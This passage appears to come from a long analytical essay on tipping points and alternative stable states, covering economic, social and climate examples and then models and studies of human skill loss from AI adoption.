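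*Places versus People* (2025), a follow-up by the same economists and two colleagues, found that the number of jobs in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, though the share of people in work stayed low and manufacturing kept shrinking. The new jobs went largely to people who had been too young to work when the shock hit, and many were in lower-paid services. The requirement that every individual be replaced therefore matters for people as well as plankton, because a town can look stuck while the workers who lost their jobs still live there, and then change as another generation takes their place.

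Recessions provide a better test of hysteresis than trade shocks because recessions end. In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, Yagan (2019) compared American local areas that the downturn of 2007 to 2009 had hit more or less hard. For each additional percentage point of local unemployment in those years, the employment rate of working-age people was more than 0.3 percentage points lower in 2015. Scaled up to the whole country, this difference accounts for over half of the age-adjusted fall in employment between 2007 and 2015. Most of the people affected had stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate would not have included them.

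Yagan found that two explanations fit best. One is that people lost skills while out of work, which would be hysteresis because the damage outlasted its original cause. The other is that local demand for labour was still weak in 2015, which would explain the low employment without hysteresis. The study also stops six years after the recession, which is a short part of a working life. By early 2020 the employment rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 was back at its 2007 level, which suggests that the country as a whole recovered slowly, though some of the harder-hit areas may not have recovered.

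### Societies

Grodzins and Schelling had described neighbourhoods that tip. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for the tipping points in American census data from 1970 to 2000. For each city and decade, they used two-thirds of the neighbourhoods to estimate the minority share at which white residents began to leave, then checked the estimate on the remaining third. In most cities, white population growth dropped sharply once the minority share passed a threshold, typically between 5 and 20 per cent. The threshold was higher in cities where white residents were more tolerant.

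Neighbourhoods just below and just above a threshold start out nearly alike and then diverge, which is better evidence for alternative stable states than a jump in a time series. The comparison resembles the divergence test, except that nobody assigned the starting points. It does not show that both outcomes last or what would reverse the change.

Later work on the same period undermines Schelling's model, in which mixed neighbourhoods are unstable and end up either all white or all minority. In a companion paper, *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?*, Card and his co-authors found that neighbourhoods below the threshold attracted both white and minority residents, so modest mixing could last. William Easterly's *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009) found that white residents left mostly white neighbourhoods at a higher rate than mixed ones, the reverse of what Schelling's model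 implies. The census data are therefore evidence of a threshold in where white people moved, but only weak evidence of two stable kinds of neighbourhood.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) comes closest to a clean experiment on people. Damon Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people and put them in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired people up and showed both members of a pair the same photograph of a face. Each proposed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched. Eventually everyone in a group was using the same name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who always proposed a different one. Most of the others switched to the new name when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, but not when the minority was smaller.

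This experiment is stronger evidence of alternative stable states in a social system than any of the census or employment data. The payoffs did not favour any one name, so many conventions could have sustained themselves under identical conditions. Use of a name was also self-reinforcing, because the payoff from using it rose with the number of people who used it. The confederates kept promoting the new convention, so the experiment did not test whether it would have survived once they left. Given the payoffs, it probably would have.

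It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the game. Players lose almost nothing by changing the name they give a face, far less than people lose by giving up a job, a religion or a political party. Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting, so 25 per cent shouldn't be treated as a law of social change.

For politics on a larger scale, the evidence comes from simulation. *Polarization and tipping points* (2021), by Michael Macy and colleagues, models something like a legislature, with two equal parties and ten issues. Each member moves towards those with similar views and away from those whose views differ too much. Macy and colleagues varied how intolerant members were of disagreement and how strongly they identified with their party. As intolerance and party identification rose, the parties moved apart abruptly at a threshold. When they fell again,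 the parties often did not come back together by the same route.

They then exposed the members to a threat, such as a pandemic, that gave everyone a common interest. At moderate levels of polarisation, the threat reunited the parties. Beyond a critical level, the members divided over the threat itself. If real legislatures behave like this, a crisis would fail to reunite the parties when polarisation was most severe.

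The result depends heavily on the assumption that people move away from views they dislike, and experiments on real people have had mixed results. Károly Takács, Andreas Flache and Michael Mäs found no such reaction in the laboratory experiments reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). But in a field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, published in 2018, Republicans who followed a liberal Twitter account for a month became more conservative. The simulation shows only that polarisation could have two stable states if people behave as assumed.

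### Is everything a tipping point?

Researchers often mention tipping points despite having few firm cases. In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), Manjana Milkoreit warns that the label has spread to many kinds of social change without enough evidence that they qualify. In a 2018 review, she and several colleagues identified four features that most definitions share: multiple stable states, abrupt change, feedbacks that drive it, and limited reversibility. Researchers often show that a change was abrupt but assume the other three features.

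The confusion comes partly from the everyday meaning of "tipping point". Dakos (2024), in *That is not a tipping point*, quotes a dictionary that defines it as the moment when a series of small changes becomes significant enough to cause a larger one. By that definition, a tipping point needs no second stable state, and going back might be easy. Some scientific definitions are nearly as broad. Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems*, call tipping points "ubiquitous", but their definition covers rapid changes that feedbacks "potentially" influence and that "could be" irreversible. They list reversibility among the questions that still need research. A reader thinking of the lake will take "ubiquitous" as a much stronger claim than this definition supports.

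Robert Kopp and colleagues go further in *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), arguing that the phrase lumps together very different processes and that a threshold whose position is deeply uncertain is a poor basis for action. Hillebrand and colleagues similarly worry that a limit tends to become a target, and they point out that fishing quotas regularly exceed the limits scientists recommend. Attention to thresholds can also distract from gradual harm, and in their data even the weakest pressures sometimes coincided with more than fivefold changes.

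Lade and colleagues reply that people who know a threshold may exist behave more cautiously, even if they don't know where it is. Hillebrand and colleagues object that participants in the experiments behind this claim had been told that the threshold was real. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports one of those experiments and weakens the claim further. Players cooperated to avoid a catastrophe when they knew where the threshold was, but cooperation collapsed when its position was uncertain. Outside the laboratory the position is usually uncertain, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point.

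The concept of alternative stable states is best defended as a set of questions rather than a slogan. The questions are whether the reinforcing feedback outweighs the balancing ones, whether the old state would last if someone restored it tomorrow, and how far the driver would have to fall before the system returned by itself. Researchers could in principle answer these questions, and the answers change what people should do. If employment in a town is recovering slowly, it makes sense to support people until it recovers. But if the town is in a second stable state, the same support could go on for decades without restoring employment, and the money might do more good if spent on one large push to raise it.

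## How a transition can go unnoticed, and how long it can still be reversed

Much of a shift between two stable states can look like ordinary slow change, both before the threshold and for a long time afterwards, even though the states are far apart.

### Slow before the fold, and slow after it

In the equation dx/dt = p + x − x³, the low state rises little as the driver p climbs from 0 to the fold at 0.385, and half of that rise comes in roughly the last quarter of the climb. Someone who extrapolates from the first three-quarters will expect only a small further rise. If the state also fluctuates by 0.1 or 0.2 from year to year, the late acceleration is hard to tell from a few years of chance fluctuation in the same direction.

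Passing the fold doesn't produce a visible jump straight away. Suppose p stands a small amount e above the fold. The low stable state has gone, but near x = −0.577, where it used to be, the terms of the equation still almost cancel. If u is the distance of x above that point (negative if x is below it), the equation there is approximately

dx/dt = e + 1.73u²

The state moves at speed e at u = 0 and faster on either side. The whole passage takes about π/√(1.73e) units of time, which is 24 units when the excess e is 0.01. Far from the fold, at p = 0, a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 0.5 units, so the passage takes nearly 50 times as long as a normal recovery.

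Suppose the system normally recovers from a small disturbance in about a year, so that one unit of time is two years. If p jumps from 0 to 0.01 above the fold and stays there, the state takes about 47 years to move from −1 to 1. Between year 7 and year 35, it moves only from −0.68 to −0.48, but it covers the second half of the distance, from 0 to 1, in little more than three years. Anyone measuring the system during those 28 years would see a slight drift and have no obvious reason to think that the old stable state no longer existed.

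A system can be slow to tip even when its driver keeps rising past the threshold. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary parts of the climate that have the same threshold, 2 °C of warming. Warming passes 2 °C in year 50 and continues at the same pace. The part that responds quickly tips almost at once, while the slow part stays close to its old state until warming has passed 2.5 °C and finishes tipping only around year 100.

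Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated systems that respond at different speeds. In the slow ones, the decline was so gradual that they found it difficult to determine exactly when the transition began, even in hindsight with the complete record.

### Change that is committed but not yet visible

A change is committed when it will happen even if its driver stays at its present level. Ecologists call one form of it extinction debt. After people clear or break up a habitat, some species in the remaining fragments have populations too small or too isolated to last, but they may take decades to die out.

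Regina Lindborg and Ove Eriksson found signs of extinction debt, the delayed loss of species after a habitat changes, in Swedish grasslands in 2004. The number of plant species in a grassland was unrelated to how well connected it was to other grasslands at the time, but strongly related to how well connected it had been 50 and 100 years earlier. A count of species would therefore have made the landscape look healthier than it was. Extinction debt doesn't require a fold or a second stable state, because any system that responds slowly enough can build one up.

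Forests are a less certain case. Chris Jones and colleagues (2009) ran a model of climate and vegetation in which ecosystems could be committed to long-term change long before anyone could observe a response. In that model, the risk that the Amazon would lose much of its forest rose rapidly above 2 °C of warming. Ritchie and colleagues, however, class Amazon dieback as fast. In their very simple model, sparse vegetation can grow at a rate of up to 200 per cent a year, much faster than a rainforest grows back, so the model probably understates how long a real forest could look healthy after its climate had become unsuitable.

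"Committed" also overstates how certain the change is, because the term assumes that the driver stays at its current level. If the driver falls in time, some or all of the change may never happen.

### A moving sense of normal

People judge change against what they remember. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among his colleagues. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and counted losses from there, so nobody measured the whole decline.

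Pauly's article was short and relied mostly on anecdote, but later surveys support it. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which species had once been plentiful but no longer were, old fishers named about five times as many as young ones.

A baseline can also shift in much less than a generation. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) compared more than two billion social media posts with local temperatures in the United States. After a few years of unusual temperatures, people stopped remarking on them, and seemed to judge the weather against the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. But the mood of their posts still worsened in such conditions, so they had not gotten used to them.

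A baseline that moves this fast would hide most of the slow passage near a fold. In the 47-year example, the state rises by 0.2 during the 28 years of creeping. Someone who compares each year with the one five years earlier would see a change of about 0.04. Long-running statistics avoid this problem, but only if somebody starts collecting them before the change begins.

### Shocks and speed

A system can also tip without its driver reaching the fold. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, distinguish two ways this happens.

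In *noise-induced tipping*, a random shock pushes a system out of its basin of attraction. Tropical cyclones, for example, can shift a coral reef to another state even when the reef is far from its threshold, as van der Bolt and colleagues point out. Because the shock is unpredictable, there is little reason to expect a warning. For rare events such as a glacial lake draining after extreme rain, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, think forecasters may at best be able to give a probability that the event will happen within a given period.

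The level of the driver still matters, because resilience shrinks as the driver nears the fold. Dakos and colleagues expect that in practice tipping commonly combines gradual change with a shock, as at Lake Apopka.

In *rate-induced tipping*, a stable state exists at every moment, but the driver changes so fast that this state moves away faster than the system can follow (*Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, 2015). Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues showed in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) that this can happen in a simple climate model without noise or a fold.

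Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, using a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. They raised and then lowered the inflow of fresh water, which can weaken the circulation. Every run followed the same rise and fall, and the runs that tipped differed from the others only in how fast the inflow changed.

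The equation with p can't tip this way while p rises but stays below the fold. The low state moves up towards the border between the two basins, and x trails behind it, on the safe side. The result changes if the driver slides the whole landscape sideways:

dx/dt = (x − s) − (x − s)³

Here the driver is s. The stable states are at s − 1 and s + 1, the border between them is at s, and no value of s removes either state. Suppose the system starts in the upper state and s rises steadily by 3. If the rise takes 10 units of time, the system trails the upper state by about 0.2 and ends up in it. If the rise takes 6 units, the border overtakes the system after about 5, and the system ends up in the lower state. The critical speed is 0.385. This equals the size of p at the fold because, measured from the moving border, raising s at speed v has the same effect as setting p to −v.

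A rule that kept s at or below 3 would allow both the safe rise and the unsafe one. Only a limit on speed would allow the first and prevent the second. Similarly, a cap on the share of decisions that an institution hands to AI might not protect the institution if it reached the cap faster than its staff and procedures could adapt. This is only a possibility, because the examples of rate-induced tipping here all come from models. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) treats it as an open question whether most tipping observed in nature is rate-induced.

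### Crossing a threshold and coming back

The delay after a fold can also work in people's favour, because it gives them a chance to bring the driver back down. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, calculated how soon they have to do it. They assume that the driver rises past the threshold, peaks and falls again in a smooth arc. The system then avoids tipping if

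d × R × T² ≤ 16

R is the most the driver exceeds the threshold, T is how long it stays above the threshold, and d describes how the system behaves near the fold. The value of d is the square of the recovery rate divided by the remaining distance to the fold, in the limit as that distance shrinks to zero.

For the equation with p, d is 6.93, so R × T² must not exceed 2.31. A peak excess of 0.01 is tolerable for about 15 units of time, and a peak of 0.04 for about 7.6. Time is squared because the system moves slowly near the fold, and its passage takes half as long when the excess is four times as large. The rule is approximate and works best for small, slow overshoots.

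Ritchie and colleagues apply it to a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Land heats up faster than the sea in summer, which draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the wind. Haze from burning fuel can weaken this feedback by reflecting sunlight. India currently reflects about 47 per cent of incoming sunlight, and in the model the monsoon shuts down if the share stays above about 53 per cent.

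Suppose the share peaks half a percentage point above that threshold, so that R is 0.005. With time in decades, d is about 318, and T² can be at most 16 / (318 × 0.005), or about 10, which limits T to about 3.2 decades, or 32 years. If the share peaks two percentage points above the threshold, four times as far, the limit is 16 years. Simulations of the full model gave about 30 and 15 years, close to the rule's limits. The model is only conceptual, and Ritchie and colleagues do not offer these figures as policy guidance.

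Under this rule, a large but short overshoot can be safer than a small, long one. In a 2021 paper, Ritchie and colleagues gave a model of the Atlantic circulation a threshold of 4 °C and tried two paths that both ended at 1.5 °C of warming. One exceeded the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle, and the circulation collapsed. The other exceeded it by 2 °C but settled in 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened severely and then recovered. Models of the monsoon and the Amazon, which respond faster, tolerated overshoots of only decades, or even years.

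Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2024), in *ESD Ideas*, combined published estimates of the thresholds and timescales of many parts of the climate. If warming settles at 2 °C, four to seven of them will most likely tip eventually. If warming peaks at 2 °C but stays above 1.5 °C for only 100 years, the most likely number falls to between two and four.

These results are evidence against treating a threshold as a point of no return, but they come from simple models of one system at a time. Random shocks make the boundary between safe and unsafe overshoots less sharp, and systems can also affect each other. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, modelled a slow system that, as it tips, drives a faster one past its own threshold. The faster system recovered if the link between them was fairly weak and tipped if it was strong.

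Such a chain can also leave less time to respond than a slow driver seemed to allow. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) found that if the second system tips while the first is still tipping, any warning typically lasts only about as long as the first system takes to tip, even though the original driver may have been building up for far longer.

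### A deadline that tightens

In the 47-year example, a longer delay means that a larger cut in the driver is needed to reverse the transition. The driver, p, jumps to 0.01 above the fold in year 0 and stays there until someone cuts it abruptly. To return the system to the low state, the cut must bring p below the level at which the boundary between the basins of attraction passes through the system's current state.

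| Year of the cut | State by then (approximate) | Level that p must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.58 | 0.385 |
| 30 | −0.52 | 0.38 |
| 40 | −0.34 | 0.30 |
| 44 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 47 | 1 | −0.385 |

For the first 20 years, bringing the driver p back to just below the upper fold is enough to reverse the transition. Even in year 40, a moderate cut still works. Within another seven years, the system is in its other stable state, and reversing the transition requires lowering p all the way to the lower fold.

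Du Plessis and colleagues point out that people take time to decide how to respond to a warning, and their response then takes time to work. In the example, if 15 years of argument and preparation followed a warning in year 30, the necessary cut would grow from about 0.015 to about 0.75. Some drivers can't fall that fast. Ritchie and colleagues note that the quickest reversals of warming in their scenarios may be impossible with available technology.

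Readers may also notice only the reassuring part of this research. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, who worked on the 2021 paper, took it to mean that slowing and reversing climate change is always worthwhile. Steven Lade, who had defended ecological thresholds against Hillebrand's criticism, worried that readers could take it as permission to do nothing for a century.

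*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is therefore right that slow change leaves time to respond, and some of that time comes after the threshold. But that later time helps only people who know they have passed the threshold and can reverse the driver. Climate scientists can measure warming and have at least rough estimates of where the thresholds lie. Nobody has a comparable estimate for society's reliance on AI. The driver there is the benefit of using AI, which may keep rising. A temporary price cut would at least end by itself, though adoption could stay high afterwards if the low price lasted too long.

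## AI adoption and the loss of unaided skill

People who hand a task to AI get less practice at it. If their skill then fades, working without AI becomes less worthwhile, so they have another reason to keep using it. In 2026 several groups of researchers modelled this reinforcing feedback to find out whether it could give a population two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with heavy AI use and low skill.

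### Practice, imitation and crowding

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imagine a large population whose members all do the same kind of task, such as writing code or making a professional judgement. Each person works either unaided or with AI, under these rules:

- A person who works unaided earns an amount equal to their skill, which is 1 for a full expert.
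- A person who works with AI earns b − cx, whatever their skill. Here b is the benefit of using AI, x is the share of the population that uses it, and c is the strength of crowding.
- Skill rises towards 1 while a person works unaided and falls towards a minimum while they use AI. The minimum is zero in the main examples.
- From time to time, each person looks at someone else at random and is more likely to copy that person's way of working if it earns more. A few people also switch for no particular reason.

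Crowding is a balancing feedback. AI-assisted work tends to look alike, and similar work is worth less where originality counts, so each new user makes AI a little less rewarding for the others. The driver is b, and the state is x.

In the simplest version, everyone who works unaided has the average skill of the population, which settles at 1 − x. The advantage of AI over unaided work is then (b − cx) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x. If c is less than 1, this advantage grows as AI spreads, because the loss of skill hurts unaided workers more than crowding hurts AI users. Random switching, at rate m, counteracts this feedback, so two stable states are possible only if 1 − c is greater than 8m.

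In the main example, c is 0.25 and m is 0.002, so the condition holds easily (0.75 against 0.016). The upper fold, where adoption jumps, is at b = 0.93, and the lower fold, where it drops back, is at b = 0.33. According to the equations, about 5 per cent of people use AI just before the jump and more than 99 per cent do after it. This fits premise 4, that ordinary indicators show little before the shift.

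This version also calls for caution because, whenever two stable states exist, very few people use AI in one and almost everyone does in the other. A profession in which about half the members had settled into using AI would not fit this pattern. Frigerio and colleagues can produce a stable state with partial adoption by making crowding grow faster or slower than x. If crowding is strong enough to outweigh the loss of skill, adoption settles at an intermediate level and there is no loop.

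### Why the loop narrows

The simplest version of the model overstates the feedback, because people who work unaided keep practising and are better than average. Frigerio and colleagues therefore track each person's skill separately. How much this matters depends on how fast skills change divided by how fast people switch between working with AI and working unaided, a ratio usually written ρ. If people switch every few days, everyone's skill stays near the average, but if they keep to one way of working for a long time, the population separates into experts and people with little unaided skill.

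Suppose half the population uses AI. In the simplest version, everyone has a skill of 0.5, and AI yields more than unaided work if b is above 0.625. If ρ is 1, the average skill is still 0.5, but people working unaided have a skill of 0.75 and AI users have 0.25. An AI user then compares their own result with that of an unaided colleague who gets 0.75, so AI yields more only if b is above 0.875.

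The loss of skill therefore has less effect on the choice between the two. The condition for two stable states becomes 1/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m, and for ρ = 1 the folds move to 0.79 and 0.96. The loop is less than a third as wide as before and disappears when ρ reaches about 2.8. Simulations of 4,000 individuals gave similar results.

A narrower hysteresis loop isn't necessarily better, because the same persistence that weakens the collective trap also divides people into a skilled group and a dependent one. Average skill doesn't show this division. When 40 per cent of people use AI, the average is 0.6 whether nearly everyone is close to 0.6 or most people are near 0 or 1.

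Frigerio and colleagues also find that making AI's output more varied can make adoption harder to reverse. More variety means less crowding, so AI stays attractive even when everyone uses it. When they cut c from 0.25 to 0.10, the upper fold only moved from 0.96 to 0.95, but the lower one fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They don't conclude that AI's output should be less varied, since variety has value of its own.

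### Relearning and the way back

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses nearly the same model, but with separate rates for losing and regaining a skill. The first version of the model has no crowding and almost no random switching, to isolate the effect of skill.

When everyone is an expert earning 1, the first person to try AI earns b, so others tend to follow only if b is above 1. How fast skills fade doesn't affect this, because nobody has lost any yet.

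If everyone relies on AI and one person stops, that person starts with almost no skill and earns very little. Their skill improves with practice, but they may go back to AI before they have improved much. The population returns to unaided work only if each such person wins over, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens when their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is higher than the payoff from using AI.

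The threshold for return therefore depends on how fast people relearn. In the main example, where ρ is 0.4, the threshold is 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises it to 0.49, so a smaller fall in the benefit of AI is enough to bring people back. Lambiotte checked the result by placing 20 unskilled non-users among 10,000 AI users. They could start a return when b was 0.30 but not when it was 0.34.

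The speed of forgetting affects how easily the population tips when b lies between the two thresholds, but it doesn't change the thresholds themselves. At b = 0.6, once skills have adjusted to the way people work, the border between the two basins of attraction is at 71 per cent adoption if skills fade slowly and at 48 per cent if they fade four times as fast.

The firm in Dixit's model hesitates before paying to enter a market. Lambiotte's AI users face no such barrier to starting, but they lose skill as they use AI, so stopping becomes harder the longer they continue.

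Adoption and average skill together still don't determine where a population ends up. Suppose b is 0.6, 70 per cent of people use AI, and 60 per cent of the whole population are experts while the rest have no skill. If all the non-users and 43 per cent of the AI users are experts, the population returns to unaided work. If only 30 per cent of the non-users and 73 per cent of the AI users are experts, everyone ends up using AI. Expertise among AI users has less influence because nobody sees what it would earn in unaided work, and it fades unless they go back to working unaided. In this example, the same amount of skill has about three times as much influence if a non-user holds it.

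A temporary advantage can also have a lasting effect. Lambiotte started with a population that made little use of AI at b = 0.6, temporarily raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. In these simulations, people chose at random in 2 per cent of their decisions so that adoption could start. When the advantage lasted 15 units of time, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI. At 16 units, 30 per cent did, and at 17, all did. Seventeen units is a little over three times the period in which skills adapt, or roughly four months if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week.

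The critical length depends on the assumptions. It was about 24 units when only 0.5 per cent of decisions were random, and about 37 when skills faded at a quarter of the original speed. "Locked in" means only that adoption was still high 400 units later, or about eight years if each unit is a week.

### A claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85 per cent of full human ability. Their model tracks average human skill and the share of work that people delegate to AI. In it, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and more still when other people delegate. They learn by practising, but learning also requires some existing skill, so a population with almost none recovers very slowly.

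The figure of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 individuals over 200 steps, and it marks where average skill fell most steeply as AI improved. Skill was 0.59 when AI was at 0.85 and 0.16 when it was at 0.90. Chance fluctuations pushed people across the border between the two basins before the skilled state disappeared. The equations have no threshold at 0.85, and the state in which people keep their skills remains stable until AI reaches 1, the point at which Lambiotte's experts start to adopt it.

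Park and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to noise-induced tipping. But such a threshold depends on the amount of noise and the length of the simulation. Their threshold also ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed other assumptions. It shouldn't be treated as a property of AI or of people.

| Model | Unaided state disappears above | AI-reliant state disappears below |
|---|---|---|
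| Frigerio and colleagues, average skill only | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, individual skill, ρ = 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Lambiotte, almost no random switching | 1 | 0.32 |
| Lambiotte, 2 per cent random choices | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Park and colleagues, equations | 1 | never |

The benefit or ability of AI is measured on a scale where an expert working unaided scores 1. The models give fairly similar results for when experts would adopt AI, but widely different results for when anyone would return to unaided work. The "Never" in the last row is due in large part to averaging. Lambiotte shows that if everyone has the same average skill, the threshold for return falls to zero, because nobody works unaided long enough to become skilled. In models that follow individuals, a few people can relearn the skill and lead the others back.

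Park and colleagues' model is based on little data. They estimated how fast skills fade in four fields from one measured decline in each, and they concede that a model with one adjustable number will always fit one data point. Some of the figures also don't really measure fading skill. In aviation, 38 per cent of pilots failed certain tasks in a simulator, and Park and colleagues treated this as a 38 per cent loss of skill.

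Park and colleagues' main test used mathematics scores from PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and their model accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in scores with only three adjustable numbers. But the scores end in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and schools and populations changed in many other ways over those two decades. The average score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. In any case, a modest decline can't show that a second stable state exists. Park and colleagues say the evidence bears on their rates of decay, not on whether a threshold exists, which they call a hypothesis.

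Park and colleagues also place real AI systems on their scale by dividing the systems' exam and coding scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and later models reached 0.94 or more. If the threshold were real and such scores measured job performance, professional skills would have been heading for collapse since 2023. Park and colleagues treat the scores as upper limits because passing an exam is easier than doing the job.

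### Endoscopists after routine AI use

All three models are based on the assumption that relying on AI erodes skills people already have. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of this among clinicians in only one study, on colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

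*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

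This result is worrying for experts with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, but lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers this omission important and also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remained after the adjustment.

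Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced, though the difference could be chance. Their skills may have fallen, with AI making up part of the loss, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This point is fair but not strong, because advanced adenomas were rare, at about six per hundred examinations.

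In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, this final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

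They found no lasting loss of skill in either group. They suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, relearning is fast, which in Lambiotte's model makes return easier. But the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. AI didn't help the experienced doctors at all, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their normal progress could have hidden some harm.

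Similarly, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study at a single centre, found that unaided detection did not decline after the centre introduced AI. The study compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period. Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy look unlikely, but they provide little evidence about jobs in which AI does most of the thinking.

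### Students and short experiments

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did better during practice, but after four 90-minute sessions they scored 17 per cent lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version designed as a tutor largely prevented the harm. The same paper describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who had AI while learning an unfamiliar code library mastered less of it than those who did not.

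Park and colleagues used the 17 per cent to estimate how fast skills fade, but the students hadn't mastered the material before using AI, so the figure reflects reduced learning rather than lost skill. If AI prevents learning but doesn't erode existing skill, current experts keep theirs, and the population loses the skill as new generations replace them, which would take decades instead of months.

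Short experiments have also found that people perform worse immediately after losing access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some participants AI for the first 12 fraction problems in a series and then took it away. On the last three problems, those participants solved fewer and skipped more than people who worked unaided throughout. People are unlikely to forget fractions within one session, so reduced effort is a better explanation than lost skill. Part of the gap may also come from who was in each group. More people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, and the screening for basic ability could not catch people who had copied their answers from AI.

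In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it, with no detectable loss of skill afterward.

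Nobody has yet measured the whole feedback loop, in which AI use erodes unaided skill and the loss of skill leads people to use more AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test of the first half. An organisation would introduce an AI tool to its teams in random order, so that some teams had used it for longer than others. Researchers would track unaided performance, and a separate randomised training programme would test whether extra practice prevents a decline. Testing the second half would also require records of who goes on using AI and why.

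### Which assumptions matter most

Neither Frigerio and colleagues nor Lambiotte fitted their models to data, so the folds in their models are only illustrative. The ratio ρ can still be measured. It equals 0.69 times how long people typically keep to one way of working, divided by the time an unpractised skill takes to halve. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates of weeks to months for the halving time of cognitive skills. The results in the table come from their formula, with a halving time of two months, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002.

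| People keep to one way of working for about | ρ | Two stable states when b is between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.2 | 0.46 and 0.93 |
| 2 months | 0.7 | 0.71 and 0.95 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| 1 year | 4.2 | no value of b |

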